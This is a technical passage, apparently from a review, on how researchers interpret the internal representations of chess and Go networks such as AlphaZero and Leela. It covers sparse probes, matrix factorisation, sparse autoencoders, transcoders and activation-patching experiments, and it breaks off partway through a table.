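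Two units are a very small sample, but a related network behaves similarly. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studied Leela Zero, an open Go program distinct from Leela Chess Zero. Its network has 40 residual blocks of 256 channels and, like AlphaZero's, applies a threshold after each skip connection. Most channels kept their role for many blocks at a time, and some for the whole network. Others were reset partway through and took on a new role. A block can easily reset a channel by adding a large negative number, because the threshold turns the negative result into zero.

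Du also found that some channels in Leela Zero store information about a point at a position one row away, which complicates any method that matches activations to squares. This shift leaves the top edge of the grid free for information about passing, a move that belongs to no point on the board. Chess has no passing, but AlphaZero must also store facts about the whole game somewhere on its 8×8 grid.

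### Patterns across channels

Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for groups of channels that tend to be active together. At the end of a block, each square has a list of 256 activations, none of them negative. The method approximates every such list as a sum of a few fixed patterns, called factors:

Ẑ ≈ ΩF, with Ω ≥ 0 and F ≥ 0.

Ẑ has one row for each square of each position and one column for each channel. Each row of F is a factor, a list of 256 numbers. Ω contains the weights for how much of each factor is present at each square. Ω and F are chosen to minimise the sum of squared differences between Ẑ and ΩF.

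With three channels and two factors, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), a square with activations (4, 3, 3) contains twice the first factor plus the second. Both factors include the middle channel. Because none of these numbers can be negative, factors can add but not cancel, which tends to make them easier to interpret as parts of a whole.

McGrath and colleagues fitted 36 factors to each block, or 720 for the whole network, using 10,000 positions (640,000 squares). Within a block, each square is then described by 36 numbers instead of 256. A factor's weights on the 64 squares form a map, which they laid over the board for 50 randomly chosen positions.

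Some maps show the squares that pieces can reach by moving diagonally, with separate factors for the player to move and the opponent. In the first layer, the map for the player to move includes only moves of up to three squares, and only towards the upper right. The moves develop over several blocks, as one would expect from a network that passes information between neighbouring squares. (One convolution reaches only one square, so "first layer" here probably means the first residual block, the second of the twenty stages.)

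A factor in layer 3 appears to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help the network work out exchanges. None of the input planes contains this number, so the network computes it. Another factor appears to mark possible moves for the current player, with higher weights for better ones. In one position it highlights d2, where the opponent has left a queen undefended.

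These interpretations fit most of the 50 positions, but McGrath and colleagues regard none as definitive without a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. Most factors in the later blocks remain unexplained. The researchers suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that the activations may no longer line up with the squares, or that the factors may be too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier blocks. The method also fits each block separately, so matching a diagonal-move factor in one block to its counterpart in the next requires comparing their maps.

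The maps don't show how many channels each factor depends on. A factor that marks diagonal moves could depend on one channel or on fifty, and its map would look the same. The factor's 256 entries would show the difference.

### Why a sparse probe does not prove a local code

The claim that channels specialise rests mainly on the probes, which McGrath and colleagues fitted with an L1 penalty on the weights. There is good reason to be cautious about the claim, because the penalty affects which units a probe uses. McGrath and colleagues report the same probes in the journal version but leave the claim out of its main text.

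Suppose being in check raises one unit's activation by 2.1 and a hundred other units' activations by 2, with no noise. To raise its output by 1, a probe needs a total weight of 0.476 if it uses only the strongest unit, and more if it uses any of the others. A penalty on total weight therefore leads the probe to use only that unit, although all 101 carry the information. With independent noise in each unit, averaging several would reduce the error, but the probe might still leave most of them out.

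This is a well-known property of L1 penalties. According to *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019), an L1 penalty tends to keep one of several highly correlated variables fairly arbitrarily, and small changes in the data can alter which one it keeps. To address this, *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proposed adding a second penalty on the squares of the weights. Strongly correlated variables then tend to enter or leave the model together, so a probe trained with both penalties would be more likely to reveal the other hundred units.

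AlphaZero's architecture favors storing copies of the same information at many squares. Its policy head scores each move using only the activations at the square the piece leaves, so a fact that affects many moves, such as whether the king is in check, has to influence the activations at many squares. A probe could read the fact from any one of them.

Even a unit that predicts a concept perfectly in the test positions may also respond to other things. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found many neurons in language models that almost perfectly distinguished a compound such as "social security" from other phrases containing one of its words. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. A probe that tests only whether a unit distinguishes chess positions with a fork from those without one could similarly miss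 that the unit also responds to passed pawns.

An L1-penalised concept vector identifies, at best, one set of dimensions that is enough to predict a concept, and other sets may predict it equally well. Researchers studying chess networks still claim more than this. Lomasov and colleagues, for example, say their vectors find the minimal set of neurons that distinguishes a concept and reveal which dimensions encode strategic knowledge.

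A failed sparse probe is also inconclusive. If a concept of fixed overall strength is spread evenly over all 16,384 units rather than confined to one, it changes each activation by only 1/128 as much, because 128 is the square root of 16,384. The probe's weights must then be 128 times as large in total, which makes the penalty 128 times as large too. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain their low scores for Stockfish's threats, since more specific threats, such as a queen capture, were easy to predict.

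### A channel that marks a capturable queen

McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical channel that is active at the square of the opponent's queen when the player to move can capture it, and is zero everywhere else. This code is local if the whole channel counts as one unit, because that channel alone represents the concept "the opponent's queen can be captured". If each square's activation counts as a separate unit, the code is spread over 64 units. Each of them is local for a narrower concept, such as "the queen on d8 can be captured", but none represents the general concept.

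A probe without a penalty could give all 64 units the same weight and read the concept perfectly. An L1 penalty gets in the way because queens are capturable on some squares much more often than on others. In a simplified version, with one opposing queen, a linear probe and its constant fixed at zero, let p be the share of training positions in which the queen is capturable on a given square, and let a be the activation that marks it. The best weight for that square minimises

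p(1 − aw)² + λw,

which gives aw = 1 − λ/(2pa), or zero if that is negative.

McGrath and colleagues used penalties, λ, of 0.01 or 0.1 for yes-or-no concepts. With λ = 0.01 and a channel activation, a, of 1, the probe gives a square weight only if p, the share of training positions in which the queen is capturable there, exceeds 0.5%. If p is 10% for d8, the probe outputs 0.95 for those positions, close to the correct value of 1. For a square with p = 0.3%, it outputs 0, although the channel marks the capture just as clearly. If the activation were 15 instead of 1, the output for that square would rise to 0.89. The probe's success therefore depends on the scale of the activations as well as on how the network arranges the information.

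In the earliest blocks, the network has not yet connected distant pieces, so only captures by nearby pieces can be readable, regardless of the penalty. AlphaZero's actual scores for queen captures are high in later blocks, so the penalty didn't hide this concept. The scores are not enough to determine whether the network has a channel like the hypothetical one.

### How to measure concentration

A better test would limit the number of units directly and measure accuracy at each limit. Gurnee and colleagues did this for more than 100 features in seven language models, using probes limited to at most k neurons. In one of their procedures, they fit a probe, keep the neurons with the largest weights, fit a new probe to those alone, and repeat as they lower k from 256 to 1.

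Distinguishing the codes discussed here requires two tests in addition to the curve. Researchers could remove the best unit and search again, which would reveal redundant copies. For AlphaZero, they could also limit each probe to a single channel and fit a separate weight for each of its 64 squares. The table shows the expected results for clear-cut cases.

| How the network encodes a concept | Best single unit | Next-best unit, with the best one removed | Best single channel |
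|---|---|---|---|
| In one unit | accurate | inaccurate | accurate |
| In many redundant units | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| In one channel, at a square that varies | inaccurate | inaccurate | accurate |
| In a pattern over many channels | inaccurate | inaccurate | inaccurate |

A probe can have low accuracy with one unit and high accuracy with many for different reasons. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "athlete", which a network could represent with a neuron for each sport, only one of which is active for any given athlete, or with a pattern of many active neurons that also respond to other things. The capturable queen is a chess version of the first case, with one unit for each square. A probe for one concept doesn't test whether a unit responds to others, so researchers would also have to check the unit's activation across a wide range of ordinary positions to establish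 that it is local.

Researchers can also measure how concentrated a representation is by changing activations. Du did this for ladders in Go. A ladder is a sequence of forced moves that runs diagonally across the board and fails if the defender has a stone in its path. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without such a stone and 3% with one. Du ran the network on positions without the stone, but replaced one channel's activations in the first five layers with those from matching positions that had the stone. This produced 79.9% of the change in log probability that the stone itself causes. The next-best channel produced 15.7%.

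A single channel thus carried most of the network's judgement at that stage, but the computation before and after it was spread much more widely. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help to form the signal, which together accounted for only about 40% of the channel's effect. The channel also represented less than its effect suggested, since its activations hardly changed when Du moved a stone to remove the ladder.

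Language models show a similar mixture. Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers represent many word combinations with small groups of neurons that each respond to unrelated things, while middle layers contain neurons that seem dedicated to a context such as French text. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many features extracted from language models by a dictionary method correspond to single neurons, and suggests that others are small sets of neurons active together. Lin and colleagues also use a dictionary method on Leela's transformer, because they hold that neural networks' internal representations are highly compressed in superposition.

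The units at e4 show that some of the representation in AlphaZero's first block is close to local, and one unit appears to stay close to local through all twenty blocks. There are too few of these units to tell how common near-local units are, especially in the later blocks. Outside researchers could measure this on the public Leela networks that Hammersborg and Strümke probed.

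## Sparse features that separate overlapping concepts

Examining units one at a time can miss concepts that a network represents as patterns over many units. Matrix factorisation finds such patterns, but McGrath and colleagues extracted only 36 from the 256 channels in each block. If a network stores more concepts than it has channels, researchers need a method that can find more patterns than channels. The usual choice is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the first network's activations.

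### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. It converts a list of activations, x, into a much longer list, z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e),  x̂ = W_d z + b_d.

In the encoding step, each entry of z is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. In the rebuilding step, each entry of z multiplies a direction of its own, and the sum of these directions is the reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to lower the average of

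‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty for every active entry, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each x from only a few directions. The set of directions is the dictionary, and each direction with its activation is a sparse feature.

Suppose a square has two channels and the dictionary holds the three directions from the earlier two-dimensional example, including (−1/2, −√3/2) for a fork. A fork of strength 2 gives the activations (−1, −1.73). If the encoder uses the same directions as its weights, the three sums are −1, −1 and 2, which become 0, 0 and 2 after negative sums are set to 0. Twice the third direction is (−1, −1.73), so the third feature alone represents the fork and reconstructs the activations exactly, even though neither channel represents the fork by itself.

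When two of the concepts occur together at strength 1, each halves the other's reading, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. Larger encoder weights would correct this but would make the reconstruction too long whenever one concept occurred alone.

The penalty also distorts the activations. With λ = 0.2, the best activation for an isolated feature of strength 2 is 1.9, because lowering it from 2 reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Many recent autoencoders avoid this with TopK, which keeps the K largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

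### Scoring dictionaries on known board facts

Nobody knows which features a good dictionary for a language model should contain. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used board games in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* because a program can compute many candidate features exactly. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on each of two models, one for Othello and one for chess. Both were small language models that received lists of moves, not the board. The chess model had learned from 16 million human games.

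The researchers used two scores, both based on precision and recall. A feature's precision for a concept is the share of its activations that occur when the concept is present. Its recall is the share of the concept's occurrences in which the feature is active. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

To measure coverage, the researchers found the highest F1 score that any single feature achieved for each board fact, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged these scores. Board reconstruction can use several features for each fact. In 1,000 games, the researchers first found every feature that had a precision of at least 0.95 for some fact. In another 1,000 games, they marked a fact as true whenever any of its features was active.

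| Score | Autoencoder on a network with random weights | Autoencoder on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 suggests that the dictionary often divides a fact among several features. A feature that is active only when a knight is on f3, but in just 30% of those positions, has an F1 score of 0.46. Three such features that cover different positions reach 0.95 together. The linear probes show that the activations contain a single direction for almost every fact, but the autoencoders, which had no labels, often learned narrower directions.

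They also found broader features, such as one that was active when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. Researchers still use this kind of check. *Playing Dumb* (2026), for example, scores dictionaries for Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves, on 93 labelled chess concepts.

### Imitating a layer's computation

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computes them. A transcoder addresses this by learning to predict a layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applies this to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. The transcoder is much wider than the MLP it imitates.

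Transcoders make the connections between features easier to follow. An experiment on one position may show that feature A activates feature B there, but not whether it does so elsewhere. Transcoder features take input and produce output through weighted sums, so researchers can examine the weights that connect them, which are the same for every position.

Attention needs a different imitation because it moves information between squares. Each attention layer has several heads, which weight the other squares differently when collecting information from them. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that a head can do several unrelated jobs and can share a job with other heads. They estimate that about a quarter of the units they extracted from a language model were spread over more than one head.

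Their method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), replaces the heads with thousands of narrower ones, each of which passes on a single number and writes it along a single direction. Only a few are active at each token. Training minimises the difference between their combined output and that of the original attention layer. In chess, the activation of one such attention feature at square i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ),

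where Aᵢⱼ is the proportion that square i takes from square j, and w · xⱼ is a weighted sum of the activations at j. If h7 takes a proportion of 0.8 from d3, and the weighted sum at d3 is 2, then d3 contributes 1.6. The formula therefore shows which squares the information came from.

### Features in Leela's BT4 network

Lin and colleagues applied both methods to BT4, a Leela transformer with 15 layers, 1,024 numbers per square and 32 attention heads per layer. They trained a transcoder and a Lorsa module for every layer on 12.5 million positions, or 800 million squares, from human games on Lichess. The 30 modules have 16,384 features each, or 491,520 in total. In each module, 30 features are active at each square.

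To test their interpretations, the researchers wrote a rule for each of 21 features and compared it with up to 1,000 of the feature's activations. They counted a feature as active only when its activation was above 10% of its maximum. The table shows a selection, with layers numbered from 0.

| What the feature marks | Layer and type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 0, transcoder | 100% | 100% |
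| Squares the player's bishop can reach | 8, attention | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| An opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 6, transcoder | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A mate-in-one threat by the opposing queen | 1, transcoder | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A check that forces the loss of a rook or queen | 3, transcoder | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| The destination of the network's preferred move | 14, transcoder | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| The starting square of the preferred move | 14, transcoder | 88.0% | 1.7% |
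| Every square, when the network's value exceeds 0.8 | 14, transcoder | 89.9% | 41.6% |

The simple features fit their rules best. The mate-threat feature has a precision of 67%, which is still informative because such threats are rare, but a third of its activations fall outside the rule. The last feature represents a fact about the whole position at every square, so the network holds up to 64 copies of that fact.

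The three players had Elo ratings above 2100, 2000 and 1000, and they scored transcoder features and single MLP neurons without knowing which was which. For consistency, they gave transcoder features 4.15, attention features 3.73 and neurons 2.05. The players didn't see which squares an attention feature had drawn on, which may have lowered its score. They also rated both kinds of feature as more complex than the neurons (2.25 and 2.54 against 1.45), so the features didn't score higher for consistency just because they marked simpler things.

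This is good evidence that single neurons are poor units for describing BT4 and that many directions are much better. It also shows how a representation can be both explicit and distributed. The bishop's reach can be recovered with a single weighted sum, but the direction involves many of the 1,024 channels, which also carry other features.

### A mate that the network underrated

BT4 finds 99.6% of mates in one without search. Lin and colleagues studied one that it misses, in which White can mate by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen (Qxh7+). The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for fxg7+, a pawn capture, and 26.1% for Qxd7, another queen capture.

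The researchers traced these probabilities by steering, which changes a feature's contribution during a run:

h̃ = h + α a W.

Here h is the list of activations at a square, a is the feature's activation, W is its direction and α is the size of the change. Setting α = −1 removes the feature's contribution. For each move, they selected the features whose removal most changed the move's probability. They then connected two features if removing the earlier one changed the later one enough. They call the result a reasoning pathway.

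The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry this information from d3 to h7. Their directions are very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.17 for random pairs. Blocking the link from d3 in all three lowered the probability of the mate from 28.75% to 23.35%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network spreads the information over several layers, so losing one copy, or even three, does limited damage. When they steered the features with α = −2, the probability fell to 0.7%. This result is harder to interpret because the stronger change may cancel further copies that lie along the same direction, but it also subtracts twice what the features contributed, which may produce activations that never occur in normal play.

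The mate also works only because Black's own knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending h7. An attention feature in layer 0 marks the squares that an opposing rook defends along its rank, and it is active at g7 but not at h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the mate fell to 9.32%. Four later features related to the attack on h7 became inactive, and a feature for a mating square fell by 31.5%. This result is more convincing than a fall after a deletion, because the researchers inserted a specific false fact and the output changed as it should if that fact were true.

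Most surprisingly, removing White's g2 pawn, which has no part in the mate, raises the probability of Qxh7+ to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board and removing only the feature that marks it raises the probability to 90.6%, so this one feature accounts for nearly all of the pawn's effect.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the network gives too much weight to defence. The pawn protects the queen on h3, and removing the pawn's feature weakens a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%. The queen-exchange feature tends to be stronger when the queen is protected (correlation 0.52). There is more reason to move the queen when it appears unprotected. The pawn also stands in front of the king, and without the pawn's feature, a feature for checks by an opposing rook or queen moves from g2 to g7.

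The evidence for these two steps is weaker than the evidence for the pawn's overall effect. Steering the queen-exchange feature with α = −2 raised the probability of Qxh7+ by only 3.62%, and copying the check feature to g7 lowered the probability of fxg7+ only from 35.78% to 32.58%. How the pawn leads to the missed mate is still mostly unexplained.

### Different moves use different features

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for the two most probable moves across many positions. They kept the 100 most influential features for each move, then divided the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. The last column gives the approximate number of shared features that corresponds to each average.

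| Positions | Overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Top move ahead by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Top two moves within 20 percentage points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

The researchers call this reasoning parallel and highly distributed. It is distributed in that many features contribute to each move. A stricter definition also requires different moves to share features, and these two share few. At a lower level, though, all the features at a square share the same 1,024 channels.

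The low overlap in clear-cut positions may partly be noise. If the top move leads by 80 percentage points, the second has a probability of at most 10%. The researchers prefer to trace pathways for moves above 25%, because small probabilities are more susceptible to interference.

In the later layers, the influential features are concentrated on the squares where the move starts and ends. This may not hold for AlphaZero, because Leela's output stage reads exactly those two squares.

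### How much of a feature comes from the method

Dictionary learning always returns directions, whether or not the network uses them as units. Several objections to sparse features are versions of this problem.

Many BT4 features have low recall, which Lin and colleagues attribute partly to feature splitting, in which the dictionary has several narrow features where their rule describes one broad concept. Another possible cause is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose one direction means "knight on c7" and a perpendicular one means "fork", each with length 1. A position with both needs two active features with a total activation of 2. A single feature for "knight on c7 with a fork" can reconstruct the same activations with a total of 1.41, leaving the general knight feature inactive whenever there is a fork. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves for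 a similar case that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without any loss of accuracy, so training for sparsity encourages it.

Despite this objection, when a feature with 97% precision is active, the concept is almost certainly present. But an inactive feature is only weak evidence that the concept is absent, and the boundaries between features may reflect the sparsity penalty more than the network.

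The 21 features may also be unrepresentative, because they are a tiny part of 491,520 and the researchers chose ones they could interpret. Monroe and colleagues partly address this concern with Maia-3, a transformer that predicts human moves. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features and published the first 20 from each layer, which is close to a random sample because the order is arbitrary. They report that interpretable features are common, including ones for forks and pins, and that some become clear only after seeing which squares activate them. However, they interpreted the features themselves and give no scores.

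Dictionaries also differ from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations but with different random starting weights. For a large dictionary on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a close match in the other run. TopK autoencoders, which use the same rule as the BT4 transcoders, were less consistent than those with the older penalty. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features a network truly uses.

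Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model, and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Removing the stable features, meaning those that recurred across runs, damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The individual directions of the unstable features changed between runs, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace each time. This suggests that BT4 features deserve more confidence if they recur across runs, and that the others are more reliable as a group than individually.

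Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a harsher test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, training autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automatic ratings of the features' interpretability were close to those for trained models. The random models' features were simpler, often responding to a single word or part of a word.

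Karvonen and colleagues got very different results in chess, with a reconstruction score of 0.01 for the random network. Heap and colleagues suggest that the words of a language already form a sparse code that matches meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. A simpler reason is that the chess model received only moves, so an untrained network had not learned to track the pieces. Leela receives the board itself, so an autoencoder on a random Leela network might well find features for knights and pawns. The perfect scores in BT4's first layer are therefore weak evidence of learning. Comparing trained and random networks on mate threats or the bishop's reach would be more informative.

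Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed parts of it at random values, or kept its directions close to random ones, and trained the rest on language models. These autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). A successful steering experiment therefore does not prove that a direction is part of the network's own representation. The BT4 experiments provide stronger evidence when they test a specific prediction, as with the false rook defence.

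Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most frequent features. If the same is true in chess, a dictionary will tend to miss rare tactical ideas even when it reconstructs the activations well.

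The BT4 modules leave part of the computation unexplained. They account for more than 60% of the variation in each layer's output, but only slightly more than that in some layers. The researchers steered features inside the original network, so the probabilities they measured came from BT4 itself. This avoided the errors that could have built up if they had replaced all the layers with modules at once. A pathway can still omit any influence that the dictionaries failed to capture.

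### Convolutional networks

AlphaZero clips activations at zero, which makes its single channels more likely to be meaningful units than BT4's. Sparse features also don't always improve on single channels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports on a convolutional network for Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, and finds that every interpretable feature found by the autoencoders already existed as a single channel.

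For the player's next move, the sparse features' F1 scores were on average 5.9 percentage points lower than the channels'. For a move to the left, the channel scored 85.1 and the sparse feature 76.2. A linear probe that could use all the channels scored 85.0, so combining channels did not improve the score. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied such a network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found channels that store planned moves. A high activation at a square means that a box there will move in that channel's direction.

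Sokoban is much simpler than chess, and the network in the 2024 study has only 32 channels per layer, so the result may not apply to AlphaZero. But it rules out the general claim that single units in game-playing networks are poor descriptions of what the network represents.

No published study appears to have trained a sparse autoencoder on AlphaZero itself. The closest, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024), uses convolutional Leela networks. Poupart compared positions from stronger and weaker continuations of the same game. The autoencoder had one group of features for what the continuations shared and another for what distinguished them. It had 2,048 features for 256 channels, with about 73 features active at a time, and explained 81% of the variation.

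The features Poupart presents include one that seems related to protecting pieces and one that seems to mark rook threats. Poupart picked these examples by hand and did not measure their precision or recall. Some other features responded mainly to one square or one line of play. A classifier that used all the features to tell stronger from weaker continuations had an F1 score of only 0.578, so the features captured little of the difference the method was meant to find.

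The description is also not very sparse, with 73 features active for 256 channels. Using ordinary autoencoders, Poupart found that more features tended to be active in later layers and fewer in stronger versions of the network. This is consistent with a network that combines more information in later layers and organises it more efficiently with training, though Poupart advises caution. The study doesn't compare the features with single channels on the same chess concepts, so it doesn't show whether the advantage of sparse features in BT4 extends to a network built like AlphaZero's.

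## Whether the network uses the information that can be read from it

A linear probe can show that a mate threat is easy to read from AlphaZero's activations, but not that the network uses this information to evaluate the position or choose a move. A sparse feature with a clear meaning may also have no effect on the output, so researchers have to change the feature and observe the output to find out.

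### Present, readable and used

A block's activations contain information about a concept if they determine the concept, however much computation it takes to extract. The raw input already contains the information in this sense. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the same point about language networks, whose activations contain no more information about grammar than the original sentence does.

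Information can be read from the network if a simple decoder, such as a weighted sum, can extract it. The network uses that information if changing it changes the output in a way that fits the information's content.

A probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Suppose one unit is active exactly when the king is in check, but every weight leading out of that unit is zero. A probe could read perfectly from the unit whether the king is in check, but deleting the unit would not change the network's output. A network can also use information that a linear probe can't read, as with the colours of the two bishops' squares.

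Philosophers disagree about whether representation requires use. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that ties representation to carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. On this view, a successful probe is already good evidence of representation. One difficulty for this view is explaining error. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that there is a fork only if there is one. If representation were just carrying information in this sense, a network could never misrepresent a position.

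Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets a higher standard for representation than readability. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and misrepresentation must be possible. *Representation in large language models* (2025) proposes conditions close to the first two but drops the third, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects that Harding's criteria establish only that a system represents something for a particular task, which makes the claim less general. Steiner's definition of explicitness also requires more than readability, because it appeals to function.

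The probes of AlphaZero may therefore be enough to show, under an informational theory, that the network represents mate threats. Harding's criteria also require evidence that the threats influence its evaluations or moves.

### Predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from concepts

McGrath and colleagues looked for a connection between chess concepts and AlphaZero's output by predicting the network's value, v, from a list of concepts, c:

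v̂ = tanh(w · c + b).

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, the same range as the output of AlphaZero's value head. In one version, the concepts were the differences between the two players' counts of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If the weights were 0.2 for a pawn and 0.6 for a bishop, a bishop would count as much as three pawns. If b were also zero, a player exactly one bishop ahead would have a predicted value of tanh(0.6), or about 0.54.

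The researchers fitted new weights for each saved copy of the network, using 100,000 positions. They minimised the average absolute error because minimising squared error had produced piece weights that were systematically too low. After 128,000 training steps, the weights approached the usual piece values.

Another version used six of Stockfish 8's scores, rescaled to vary by similar amounts. Material began to predict AlphaZero's value at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later, around when many concepts become readable from the activations. Space began to contribute late and kept a low weight, and imbalance received a small negative weight.

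The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper, reached similar conclusions from AlphaZero's games. Before seeing the other results, he examined random samples of 100 games between successive versions. He thought the version trained for 32,000 steps beat the 16,000-step version because it evaluated material better, and that the 64,000-step version handled king safety better in imbalanced positions.

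The regression doesn't show how the network encodes material or king safety, because it relates properties of the input to the output without using the activations. A table listing AlphaZero's value for every position would give the same weights, although it would contain no count of the pieces. The network might never count them either. It could compute how much each piece contributes on its current square, and the regression would then recover roughly the average contribution of each type of piece.

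The weights don't isolate each concept's effect on the output either. A player with an extra queen usually has more available moves, so part of the queen's weight may come from mobility.

### Testing representation and play together in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* combined probes with tests of play. The researchers studied Hex agents that another researcher, Jones, had trained with AlphaZero's method on a 9×9 board. One of the nine concepts they studied was the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other and connect the pieces.

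For each concept, the researchers built 100 test boards. On boards for helpful patterns such as the bridge, the agent won if it completed the pattern and lost if it did not. By the end of training, it could use all the helpful patterns to win. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and still made pointless moves in 25% of those tests. The probes also detected dead cells less well than most other concepts. The researchers suggest that the agent has little reason to avoid a wasted move if the result stays the same.

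The agent's play began to improve before the probes' results did. With search, the agent passed the tests earlier in training than the network did alone. The researchers infer that a concept first appears in the search and that the network then acquires it by learning to imitate the search. If so, good play by the complete program is weak evidence about what its network represents.

An agent that had learned only to interrupt a chain that is about to win might also pass these tests, because every board for a helpful pattern requires that move. The researchers also didn't check whether the agent misplayed the boards on which its activations failed to register the concept. Their results show that representation and use improve together across concepts and over training, but not that one causes the other.

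### Changing the activations

A more direct test is to change activations during a run and measure the effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of such methods, lists replacements for the original activations, including zeros, averages over many inputs, random noise and activations from another run. Replacing activations with zeros or averages is usually called ablation, and copying them from another run is called activation patching. Steering, which Lin and colleagues used on Leela's BT4 network, adds a chosen direction to the activations or subtracts it from them.

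Patching is most informative when the two runs differ in one relevant respect. Suppose White can fork a king and a rook by moving a knight to c7 in one position, and the second position differs only in having a black bishop on d6 that guards c7. If copying the activations at c7 from the second run into the first makes the knight move much less likely, the network uses information in those activations to judge the move.

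Researchers often report such effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0. If the log odds fall by 1.88 from there, the probability drops to about 13%.

All these methods can put a network into a state that no real position produces. McGrath and colleagues raise this concern about AlphaZero and note that the later computation might become incoherent. Changing the position instead doesn't fully avoid the problem, because chess concepts depend on one another. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

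Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how easily patching creates unnatural states. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. They prove that trying every combination eventually produces a point outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

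They also constructed a small network in which an intervention gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. The network has four activations, a, b, c and d, which feed three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network assigns an input to class A if the activations of the three units add up to more than zero. In chess, class A could be positions with a fork and class B positions without one. The difference between the two classes' average activations is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the intervention adds this difference to each class B state.

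| State | Activations | Units 1, 2, 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, natural | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, natural | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, natural | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, natural | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
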